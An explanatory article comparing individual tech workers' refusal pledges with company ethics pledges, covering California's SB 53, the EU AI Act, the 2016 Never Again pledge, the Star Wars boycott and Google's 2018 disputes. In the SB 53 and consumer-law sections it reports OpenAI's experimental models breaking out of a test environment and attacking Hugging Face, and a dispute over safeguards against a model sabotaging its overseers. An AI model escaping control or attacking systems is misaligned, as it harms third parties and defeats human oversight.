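# Employee refusal pledges and company ethics pledges: whether individual tech workers' commitments constrain their employers

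## Two kinds of pledge and who can enforce each

A refusal pledge is an individual's public promise not to do specified work, even if their employer asks. After the 2016 presidential election, thousands of US technology workers signed the Never Again pledge, promising not to build databases that would let the government target people by race, religion or national origin. Others have since made similar promises, mostly about weapons, surveillance and the development of advanced AI. A company pledge is a firm's public statement of what it will or will not do. It can be a page of ethics principles, a usage policy for customers or a long technical document on safety.

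An engineer's promise not to build something does not by itself stop the employer from having it built, because the employer is not a party to the promise and can give the work to somebody else. A company pledge can cover the whole project, which the firm controls, but the executives who made the pledge can usually revoke it. Whether either kind of pledge constrains an employer depends on who can notice a breach and who can impose consequences for it.

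### Pledges, petitions and agreements

The Never Again pledge is among the most demanding refusal pledges. Its signers promised to object inside their organisations, then to speak out publicly. If their employers still forced them to take part in the misuse of data, they pledged, "we will resign from our positions rather than comply." The pledge's trigger, meaning the event that obliges a signer to act, is an order to take part in that misuse.

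The best-known company pledge is probably Google's AI Principles of 2018, in which the firm ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ..."

A petition is a letter asking the employer or a government to act, and it commits the signers to nothing. In the same year, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Anyone who signed could keep working on any project at Google without breaking their word. The Never Again pledge's organizers cared about this difference, and explain in *About the pledge organizers* that they wanted a "specific, action-oriented pledge" with hand-checked signatures because, in their experience, empty gestures can keep people from doing anything substantive.

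A union agreement is a contract, and it can give workers a right to refuse. It requires union recognition, meaning that the employer has accepted, voluntarily or under an order, that the union bargains for a group of workers. Summarizing its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, the Writers Guild of America writes that "the company can't require the writer to use AI software." If a studio punishes a writer for refusing, the guild can take the studio to arbitration. American courts enforce such agreements, but British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless the two sides state in it that it is.

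| | Refusal pledge | Company pledge | Petition | Union agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The individual signer | The firm, through its executives | Nobody | Employer and union |
| To whom | Fellow signers and the public | Customers, staff and the public | Nobody; the letter is a request | Each other |
| What triggers the duty | An order to do the named work | A product or customer that falls within the text | No duty arises | The event named in the clause |
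| Who can detect a breach | The signer and close colleagues | Staff on the project; now and then a reporter or outside tester | No breach is possible | The workers it covers and their representatives |
| Who can punish a breach | Peers, by disapproval | Management; a court or regulator if some law gives it a hold | Nobody | An arbitrator or a court |
| Who can cancel the promise | The signer, at any time | Management, at any time | Nothing to cancel | Both sides together, or expiry |

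### What binds the signer

Only signers' consciences and their peers can enforce a refusal pledge. The Never Again pledge's organisers describe signing as "a request to be held accountable by our peers" and say that a public promise makes people more likely to carry out a private decision. Some research supports that idea. The Outline's *Reasons to be skeptical of Silicon Valley's "Never Again" pledge*, published soon after the launch, noted that pledges have worked for voting, wearing seat belts and recycling, but less well for sexual abstinence. Voting, wearing a seat belt and recycling are easy, whereas resigning means giving up a salary, so those successes are weak evidence that engineers would keep a refusal pledge.

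Peers also have to know about a breach to enforce a pledge. If a signer quietly helps build a database that the pledge forbids, the only people who know may be perhaps four colleagues working on the same database.

Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed at will, the default under which either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer can therefore immediately fire a signer who refuses a task, and the pledge is no defence. The organisers warned signers of this risk and asked people not to pressure anyone into signing. US labour law does forbid punishing workers for protected concerted activity, meaning joint action over pay or working conditions, but an objection to what the company sells does not fit easily within that definition.

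At-will employment also lets a worker leave without anyone's permission. An employer can make leaving harder, for instance with shares that the worker forfeits by going early or with a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company. A foreign worker may also lose a visa. But the employer cannot prevent the resignation, so resigning is the only part of a refusal pledge that the signer fully controls.

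### What binds the company

A company's management enforces its ethics pledge and can also rewrite it. Google removed the line about weapons from its AI principles in February 2025 and needed no outsider's consent. A public promise is generally not a contract if nobody has given anything in return for it.

Even finding out whether a firm has kept its word can be hard. When The Outline asked the signatories of a 2016 pledge on diversity in hiring whether it had changed anything, five companies said they were making progress and another 15 gave no meaningful answer. The signatories had given up very little by making that pledge. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI developers' safety policies, examined promises with more at stake. It reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies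 tend to put the release first. The group campaigns on this subject, so its reading of any single case deserves some caution, but one would expect this pattern when the same executives write the rules, decide whether they have been broken and want the model released.

The picture changes when an outside body gains a hold on the text. There are four main ways for that to happen.

#### Contracts with customers

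If a firm promises in a sales agreement not to do something with a customer's data, the customer can sue if the firm breaks the promise, and the firm cannot remove the clause without the customer's consent. Ethics pledges seldom work like this, because they usually restrict what the customer may do. A supplier that has publicly pledged that its AI will not guide weapons keeps that pledge by restricting the buyer's use in the contract. Only the supplier can enforce that restriction, and the supplier and buyer can agree to delete it. Members of the public cannot sue because they are not parties to the contract. Some government customers want "any lawful use" terms, which let them use an AI system for anything the law allows. A supplier that signs those terms gives up its means of keeping the pledge.

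#### California's SB 53

California has gone a long way towards turning a developer's own words into a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Under the section that California (2025) added to its business code, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty falls on companies that train the most computationally demanding models and take in more than $500 million a year. The framework has to describe, among other things:

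- the thresholds at which the developer would regard a model as capable of causing a catastrophe, which the Act defines roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- the mitigations it applies when a model reaches a threshold;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its handling of risks from models that it runs only inside the company.

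The developer chooses what to promise under each heading. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The Act holds a developer to the current version of its framework, but the developer can still weaken it. The developer must publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and no official has to approve the change.

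The penalties are also modest. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue floor, one maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the companies in the public debate are many times larger. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, so an employee who witnesses one cannot, and neither can a customer.

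A dispute over wording arose within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's safety thresholds. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its overseers, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

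OpenAI may well have been right about its own intentions, but when a developer can be penalized for violating a document it drafts itself, it has an incentive to draft loosely to reduce the risk of a penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the statutory minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Breaches are also hard for outsiders to detect. They can compare a published framework with a published safety report, as the Midas Project did, but only the company has the test results. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode then told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "critical," a level at which OpenAI had promised safeguards before any further development,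 but Calvin could only ask the company whether they had. Employees are more likely to know, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of workers whom the Act protects when they report a danger, and had excluded contractors altogether.

California said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislature's session closed at the end of that month. Among the bills that became law, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up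 a state-recognised system of independent AI auditing. Auditors could in time supply some of the detection that SB 53 lacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states with similar frameworks.

#### Consumer law

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both laws are far older than SB 53. The argument relevant to company pledges concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs,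 weeks earlier, that its AI agents had got out.

No court has ruled on any of this yet. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. State attorneys general had warned OpenAI in August that it might have broken consumer-protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

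Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which they cannot do under SB 53. Four days before the state sued, a group of non-profits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint quotes the companies' executives on the chance of catastrophe and asks the court for an order against the companies. A private plaintiff must show a loss of money or property, which could be a serious obstacle.

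A firm's ethical claims can fall within this law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a citizen to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled before trial, and the rule about lost money or property took effect in 2004. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive statements that matter to consumers' choices.

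Consumer law works best on statements of present fact, such as "we monitor every test." A promise about the future, such as "we will not build weapons," is much harder to call false on the day the firm publishes it, and a firm that withdraws the promise before changing course has deceived nobody. Unfortunately, because deception law penalises gaps between words and conduct, a cautious general counsel can also reduce the company's legal risk by advising it to promise less. SB 53 partly prevents this for large AI developers by requiring them to publish something.

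#### The EU AI Act

In the European Union the main duties come from legislation, so a company cannot drop them by changing its published policy. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

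A voluntary code of practice from 2025 links company pledges to the Act, and on paper this is the strongest of the four ways to enforce a pledge. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to writing and following a safety framework, and can then cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. Departing from the framework is not an offence in itself, but it gives the Commission a reason to ask how else the developer is meeting its duties. A large firm that fails to meet them could be fined hundreds of millions of euros.

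The Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or firms use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 has a comparable gap, since amendments listed in the California State Assembly's analysis exempted risks from lawful federal government activity. Both laws concern large-scale accidents and misuse, whereas the refusal pledges of the past decade have mostly concerned weapons, surveillance and deportation. On those subjects, a company's matching promise has hardly any outside enforcer, so enforcement is left to its staff.

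### What a threat to resign is worth

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining from within. He argued that complaints carry weight because people could leave, but that when leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the people most inclined to speak up. A refusal pledge with a resignation clause tries to strengthen voice with the threat of exit, which a petition lacks.

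How much weight exit adds is partly a matter of arithmetic. On a simple model the employer gives way if

N × p × C + R > V

where N is the number of people threatening to leave, p is the chance that each of them does, C is the replacement cost, R is the damage to the firm's reputation and V is the value of the project. Replacement cost means what the employer loses in money, time and knowledge when a given worker goes. V should count only what the project earns beyond the next best use of the same people, plus whatever the employer would pay to avoid a reputation for yielding.

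In the formula, p is the employer's estimate of how likely the signers are to follow through, so their private resolve affects the outcome only as far as management can see it. A threat is credible when the other side believes it will be carried out, because the people making it can bear the consequences or have already committed themselves. Savings, a rival's job offer or a public promise raise the estimate, and a large mortgage lowers it.

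Three cases show how differently the terms can combine. All the figures are invented.

Suppose 3,000 employees of a large company sign a pledge against a project worth $50 million. Management expects a dozen of them to leave, so p, the expected share of signers who leave, is 0.004. At $300,000 each, the departures cost $3.6 million, and bad publicity adds $5 million. The total of $8.6 million is far below $50 million, so the project goes ahead. The company would break even if 150 people left, or one signer in twenty. If only 300 people signed and a dozen left, the departures would cost the employer the same, although the longer list probably makes for worse headlines.

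Now suppose that only one engineer understands a system on which the firm's main product depends. Losing this person would delay the product by a year and cost $40 million. Management puts the chance of a resignation at 60 per cent, for an expected loss of $24 million, and adds $1 million for publicity. The disputed project is worth $15 million, less than the $25 million total, so the firm drops it. But the engineer can lose this leverage quickly. If two colleagues have six months to learn the system, the cost of losing the engineer might fall to $10 million and the total expected loss to $7 million, in which case the firm goes ahead with the project.

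In the last case, 450 of a company's 500 employees threaten to leave over a decision worth $200 million to the people in charge. Each has a 50 per cent chance of leaving and would cost $1 million to replace, so the expected loss is $225 million. Adding $20 million for damage to the company's reputation brings the total to $245 million, which is more than the decision is worth, so management backs down. The formula probably understates the pressure because it assumes every departure costs the same. When nearly everyone leaves, few people remain to train the newcomers, so each replacement costs more. Employees are also more willing to leave when many of their colleagues are leaving.

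A threat that clears the bar on paper can still fail, and there are two usual reasons.

An employer can give the task to someone who did not sign. Suppose the company with 3,000 signers has 20,000 employees, and the disputed project needs 40 engineers. That leaves 17,000 people who have promised nothing. If half of the original team refuses, a manager moves those 20 people to other work and finds 20 willing replacements. If each refusal costs $20,000 in lost time, an invented figure, the total is $400,000. Refusal without resignation is therefore cheap for a big employer, and it may suit both sides because the signer keeps a clear conscience and the employer gets its product. But if only 50 people in the company have the necessary skill and 45 of them have signed, the other five cannot fill 40 places. The pledge's effect therefore depends on the share of signers among those who could do the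 work, which signatures from other departments do not raise. Even when that share is high, the employer can hire, use a contractor or buy a smaller firm. Over several years it can also recruit people who do not mind the work, and each objector who leaves makes the next pledge weaker.

The other reason is that an employer can break a coalition with retention offers. In the example of the company of 500, management offers $400,000 each to the 150 signers it most wants to keep, at a total cost of $60 million. Each one's chance of leaving drops to 5 per cent. The other 300 signers notice that their most valuable colleagues are staying, and their chance of leaving drops from 50 to 20 per cent. Expected departures fall from 225 to 67.5. Departures, publicity and retention offers together cost $147.5 million, which is less than the $200 million at stake, so management can refuse to concede.

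An employer's offers to individual signers work partly because they are private. Signers can't see who has accepted, so they have to guess how many others will still walk out, and their estimates fall over time. A conditional pledge, which binds only once a stated number of others have made it, spares people the fear of going first, but the employer can still make offers after that number is reached.

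## The Never Again pledge of 2016

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Donald Trump refused to rule out a database of all Muslims in the United States. Soon after the election, photographs showed Kris Kobach, a member of the transition team, carrying a plan to revive NSEERS. Kobach had helped design this programme after the attacks of September 2001, and it had registered mainly Muslims on temporary visas. According to a letter by 22 advocacy groups, printed in The Intercept's *Following Intercept Report, 22 Organizations Urge Tech Firms to Reject Muslim Registry* (2016), the programme led to deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 people in its first year but never to a terrorism conviction.

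In late November, technology workers met at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company, to discuss how the new administration might use their work. It was the first meeting of Tech Solidarity, a series organised by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at Slack, left wondering how workers could influence their own companies, as Yachot (2017) recounts in *How Technology Workers Are Organizing to Resist Trump*. Honeywell drafted a pledge with Ka-Ping Yee, Valerie Aurora and others, and more than 50 people helped write it, check names and run the website. They published it on 13 December, the day before executives from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google's parent company and other firms met Trump in New York.

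The pledge opened with about 60 names. It had more than 100 by that afternoon, according to the Reuters report in Fortune's *Tech Employees Vow Not to Help Trump Surveil and Deport Immigrants* (2016), and over 1,300 two days later. Signers submitted their names through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or by email with some proof of identity, such as a LinkedIn profile. Volunteers checked each one. After about a week the organisers stopped publishing new names because the work was wearing the volunteers out, as they explained in neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here*. Published totals range from "over 2,500" to "nearly 3,000." The best figure is probably the 2,843 in Fast Company's *Tech Workers Revolt* (2018), because it is exact and dates from well after the list closed.

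The pledge's signers were spread thinly across companies. When the list had about 1,300 names, BuzzFeed News found dozens of Google employees on it, 13 from IBM (which had about 380,000 employees at the time), ten from Apple, five from Amazon, four from Uber and one from Oracle.

### What the signers promised

The pledge begins with broad refusals to build a database of people based on their religion and to "facilitate mass deportations." The specific commitments that follow are narrower. Signers refuse to help create databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin, but none of the commitments mentions deportation. An engineer who maintains ordinary office software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the main deportation agency, would have to decide alone whether that work breaks the pledge.

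Signers also promise to argue inside their organisations for collecting less data, destroying dangerous datasets, encrypting more and insisting on proper legal process when the government asks for records.

When signers discover a misuse of data that they consider illegal or unethical, the pledge commits them to steps short of resignation, from objecting internally to speaking out publicly. Signers with the authority to stop the misuse must use every available legal defence. Signers without it must resign, but only if their organisations "force us to engage in such misuse."

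Suppose a company wins a contract to build a registry, and 30 of its engineers have signed the pledge. A manager asks one of them to design the database, and the engineer refuses. The manager then looks at the published list of signers, which was checked by hand to make the pledge serious, and gives the job to someone who isn't on it. The pledge doesn't require any of the 30 to resign, even if they all know about the project, because the company hasn't forced any of them to take part.

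The duty to speak out is harder for the employer to escape, because it applies to any misuse a signer discovers, no matter who is doing the work. Thirty engineers denouncing the project by name could seriously embarrass the company. But a registry might well be classified. Engineers on other teams might then never hear of it, and those who did could face prosecution for talking about it.

### Public promises and follow-through

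Honeywell dismissed petitions as a form of begging, according to Digital.NYC. Cegłowski hoped the pledge would give workers leverage as well as express their conscience, telling Quartz, "We want people to be afraid of the political power of their employees." The organisers told The Outline that they did not yet know whether the pledge would matter, but hoped signers facing a hard decision would at least know they weren't alone.

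The claim that a public promise makes people more likely to act has decent support. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) pooled 384 effects from randomised trials covering 16,523 people. Setting a goal improved behaviour by 0.34 standard deviations on average, which puts the typical person with a goal ahead of about 63 per cent of those without one. Goals worked better when people set them publicly or as a group, and the Never Again pledge was both public and collective. *Commitment and Voluntary Energy Conservation* (Pallak and Cummings, 1976), a field experiment, compared public and private promises directly. Homeowners who agreed to have their names published increased their gas and electricity use less than those who had promised privately.

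Pledges tend to have modest effects on real decisions. *Walking the Walk?* (2018) reports randomised trials that Costa, Schaffner and Prevost ran with an environmental group during the 2016 election. Asking young people to pledge to vote raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points compared with standard reminders, and by 5.6 points among people who had never voted before. In *Commitment and Behavior Change* (2013), Baca-Motes and colleagues asked hotel guests to commit to reusing towels and gave them a lapel pin. Those guests were over 25 per cent more likely to hang up at least one towel.

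Suppose that, without a pledge, five in a hundred engineers would resign rather than build a registry. If a pledge had the full effect found in the voting trials, about nine would. Even that estimate is generous, because resigning is a much greater sacrifice than voting. An engineer who signed in 2016 also might not be ordered to build a registry until years later, whereas the voters had to remember their promise for only weeks.

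Abstinence pledges are a closer match on both counts, because keeping one requires sacrifice over several years. Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient Teenagers?*, compared American teenagers who had pledged with non-pledgers who had held similar attitudes beforehand. Five years later the two groups were about equally likely to have had sex before marriage, and 82 per cent of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. People who sign a pledge are often those who would have behaved that way anyway, which also makes the engineers' pledge hard to assess. The study was not a randomised trial, but its matching deals with this problem. Adults who sign a political pledge may be more likely to remember it, but the Never Again organisers had no staff to follow up with signers.

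### What the companies did next

In November 2016, before the pledge existed, The Intercept asked nine firms whether they would help build a Muslim registry. *Of Nine Tech Companies, Only Twitter Says It Would Refuse to Help* (The Intercept, 2 December 2016) reported that after two weeks only Twitter had refused. Microsoft would not discuss hypotheticals, and most of the others did not answer. Within a week of the pledge's launch, the companies' positions looked very different.

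| Company | Answer to The Intercept by 2 December | Signers counted by BuzzFeed News | Position by 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Would not help | Not given | Would not help |
| Facebook | No answer | Not given | Would not help |
| Microsoft | Declined to discuss | Not given | Would not help |
| Google | No answer | Dozens | Would not help |
| Apple | No answer | 10 | Would not help |
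| IBM | No answer | 13 | Would not help |
| Uber | Not asked | 4 | Would not help |
| Amazon | Not asked | 5 | No answer |
| Oracle | Not asked | 1 | Declined to comment |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, SRA International, CGI | No answer or declined | Not given | No refusal on record |

Yachot, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, concluded that the activism was effective. Honeywell had joined the ACLU's staff by then, so the assessment was not independent, but the timing is consistent with it. So many employees signed within three days that executives must have noticed, and some signers were managers and executives themselves.

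But the companies were under pressure from several sources. The 22 advocacy groups wrote to eight of them on 12 December, the day before the pledge appeared, and Google and Facebook had already told The Intercept that they were working on a reply. America's Voice, an immigration advocacy group, credited the advocacy groups' letter for Facebook's statement and described the pledge as a separate effort. BuzzFeed News reporters were also putting the question to one company after another, which made it awkward not to answer. Mic's *Tech workers vow not to build Muslim registry* reported that the pledge was itself written in response to The Intercept's survey, so the survey could have produced both the pledge and the companies' answers.

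The signer counts don't show whether the pledge influenced the companies' replies. Uber said no with four known signers, while Amazon stayed silent with five. Oracle had only one signer, but its silence probably had more to do with its chief executive, Safra Catz, who had just joined Trump's transition team. The pledge may well have hastened some replies, but there is no good reason to think the companies feared losing staff.

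The companies also gave up very little by ruling out work on a registry. The Intercept's *Facebook Finally Says It Will Not Help Build Muslim Registry* (2016) quoted a spokesperson as saying that nobody had asked Facebook to build one. Google and Apple told BuzzFeed News that they had not been asked either, and Google added that the proposal did not seem to be under consideration. Booz Allen Hamilton, SRA International and CGI, which did a large part of their business through government contracts, were more likely to bid for such a project, and none of them appears to have ruled it out.

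The government never offered a registry contract. The outgoing Obama administration repealed the dormant NSEERS rules in late December 2016, and in January Trump turned to restricting entry from several mainly Muslim countries. Because the pledge's main trigger never occurred, the absence of a registry is not evidence that the pledge worked.

### Resignations

No public record shows a signer resigning because an employer ordered work that the pledge forbids. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had advised the organisers and helped with the website, left Google in early 2019 over other matters, including the company's handling of sexual harassment. Some signers may have left quietly, and any who turned down an assignment and were given another would have had no reason to tell anyone.

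The broader promise about deportation came closer to being tested at GitHub, by then a Microsoft subsidiary. In October 2019 its chief executive, Nat Friedman, told staff that the company would renew a contract with ICE. Sophie Haskins, a staff engineer, decided to leave if GitHub had not cancelled the contract by the end of the month, and gave notice on 28 October. In Vice's *Why I Quit GitHub*, Haskins said that resigning might have no more effect than staying to organise, but that the decision was a matter of conscience: "I was choosing based on what I can stomach." Haskins had found it especially useful to be advised to settle on a moral limit early, before having to choose under pressure. The Never Again organisers had hoped a pledge would help its signers do this. However, Haskins did not mention the pledge, and nobody had ordered Haskins to work on the contract.

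Haskins reported that a quarter of the company, including half of its engineers, had signed a letter demanding that GitHub cancel its contract with ICE. At least five people had resigned by mid-November, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *At least five employees quit GitHub over its contract with ICE* (2019), which put the contract's value at $200,000. Friedman had already promised $500,000 to non-profits working against Trump's immigration policies, so GitHub can't have been protecting the contract's revenue. It was more likely protecting its parent's relations with the government, or its freedom to choose customers without a staff vote, and the resignations were not enough to outweigh that.

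A promise by engineers at Google or Stripe does not stop government agencies from turning to a company that wants the work and whose staff are willing to do it. One such company is Palantir, a data-analysis firm that has helped immigration agents find people under deportation orders, according to *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Some former Palantir employees condemned the work in NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025), but they had already left and could no longer refuse it.

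### The "Star Wars" boycott

An earlier refusal pledge gives some evidence of what happens when a large share of a profession signs. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan critics called "Star Wars," to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from colleagues who promised "neither to solicit nor accept" research money from the program.

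By the spring of 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including roughly 3,700 professors or senior researchers. At the 20 leading physics departments, 57 per cent of the faculty had signed. Nobody could calculate such a share for the Never Again pledge, which was open to anyone who worked in technology.

The promise was also easier to check and harder to evade. A professor who took the programme's money would usually have to name the sponsor in publications, where colleagues could see it. Professors choose which grants to seek, so no manager could reassign the work. But most signers kept their salaries, and many worked in fields that the programme would never have funded.

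Spending on the initiative nevertheless rose from about $1.4 billion in the 1985 fiscal year to more than $3 billion in 1987. Most members of the best physics departments had signed, but they were a minority of the people who could do the work. The organisation running the initiative received thousands of proposals from other academics. Most of its budget went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, where few people had signed.

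The boycott's political effect is harder to judge. Congress repeatedly gave the programme much less than Reagan had requested, and the signatures helped opponents argue that scientists doubted it would work. But Congress was also trying to cut the deficit, and many of the programme's critics had not signed. *Discursive Choices* (2007), Rebecca Slayton's history of the boycott, describes how the organisers tried to combine technical and political objections without losing their standing as experts. On that reading, the pledge mattered more as a public statement by experts than as a refusal to work.

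In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on software, giving up a consultancy that paid $1,000 a day. He then published short essays explaining why nobody could trust the system's software to work the first time it was needed. *Arguments that Count* (Slayton, 2013) describes how these essays helped make software reliability a central issue in the debate. The panel carried on without Parnas and concluded that the software was feasible with a different design, but the government still had to answer his essays.

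### Students and recruiters

Students have tried to apply the same pressure before they are hired. In 2018 students at Stanford and elsewhere promised not to interview at Google unless it gave up military work. In 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 universities pledged not to work for Palantir because of its contracts with ICE. In 2024 more than 1,100 students and young workers from over 120 universities said they would refuse jobs and internships at Google and Amazon until the companies dropped a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

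These pledges have a simple trigger, a job offer or an interview, which the employer cannot avoid by reassigning work. Signers give up less than they would by resigning, particularly if they have other offers. But the employer may never notice, because someone who doesn't apply looks the same as someone who was never interested. American universities award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing each year, so 1,100 signers spread across many subjects and year groups leave recruiters with plenty of other candidates.

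There is little evidence that the pledge affected hiring. Palantir grew from about 2,400 employees in mid-2020 to more than 3,900 at the end of 2024, so the pledge did not stop it from growing. It might have hired faster or better without the campaign, and before its 2020 stock-market listing it warned investors that activists' criticism could make employees dissatisfied. The best evidence that graduates can hurt an employer's recruiting comes from Facebook, where no such pledge was involved. In 2019 CNBC reported, citing former recruiters, that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85 per cent to between 35 and 55 per cent after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Facebook disputed the figures. If they are roughly right, the scandal, which put off graduates in general, hurt recruiting far more than any pledge by a group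 of committed signers has been shown to.

### ICEout.tech

In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Technology workers responded with an open letter, ICEout.tech. The letter is a petition, although Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech* calls it a pledge. The signers asked their chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, to cancel all company contracts with the agency, and to speak out against its violence. They did not promise to refuse any work, or to resign if the executives did nothing.

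They based their argument on the executives' leverage rather than their own. They wrote that industry leaders had called the White House in October 2025 and persuaded Trump not to send federal forces into San Francisco.

More than 450 people had signed by 26 January. Only about 270 gave their names, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026), and the rest listed a job title or an employer. The organiser, Anne Diemer, said people feared being picked for the next round of layoffs and needed their health insurance. In 2016 the organisers had published every signer's name. Employers had since become less tolerant. Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* finds that workers' successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that staff pressure cannot cancel.

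The companies mostly stayed silent at first. Axios contacted more than a dozen of them for *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026), and Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce did not reply. When asked similar questions in 2016, several of the same firms had publicly refused to build a registry. But nobody had asked them to build it, whereas the contracts at issue in 2026 already existed.

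Some individuals did speak out, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told employees in an internal note that ICE "is going too far," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026). His note partly met the letter's request for public criticism, but the letter may not have prompted it, since the killings had shocked many people in the industry who had no connection with the letter. No large technology company appears to have cancelled an ICE contract because of the letter. In July, *ICE and the Architecture of Authoritarianism* (Jackson, 2026) still described billions of dollars in technology spending by the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department.

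Outside pressure led some smaller suppliers to change their plans. When residents of Shakopee, Minnesota, heard that ICE planned to lease a warehouse from a local developer, Opus, they and their neighbours flooded the company with calls, and by 11:30 that morning its chief executive had told a state legislator that the deal was off. Berlin (2026), who describes the episode in *It's ICE or us*, campaigns against ICE's suppliers and has reason to pick successes. Opus was also a much easier target than Google, because it had one deal to lose and little experience of public anger.

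A separate petition at Google had more than 900 signers by 6 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026), and about 1,500 by mid-March. Two signers told Hendrix (2026), in *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*, that management had not responded. By then they were describing fairly small demands, including a question-and-answer session on the contracts and disclosure of Google's ties to the agencies. One of them, an infrastructure engineer identified only as Alex, pointed out that work on Google's basic systems indirectly supports every product, including those that ICE uses. Such an engineer would find it hard to apply a promise to refuse particular projects, because no single assignment stands out as objectionable.

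Hendrix asked them both what would make them leave. Alex planned to stay, arguing that if everyone who objected resigned, only people who didn't care would remain. Alex was also confident that Google's leaders would be very glad to see the unhappy employees leave.

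## Google in 2018: Project Maven, the air gap refusal and Dragonfly

In 2018 Google employees opposed three projects: Project Maven, an AI system for analysing military drone footage; the air gap, a security feature that would have helped the company win classified contracts; and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Thousands signed a petition against Maven, a handful of engineers refused to build the air gap, and opponents of Dragonfly tried an open letter, resignations and a strike fund. Google retreated on all three projects, but employee opposition contributed more to some of those retreats than to others.

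### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Its chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted Google more than any other supplier. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, says Cukor had approached Google's research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google's cloud division, which was looking for customers, signed an 18-month contract in September 2017.

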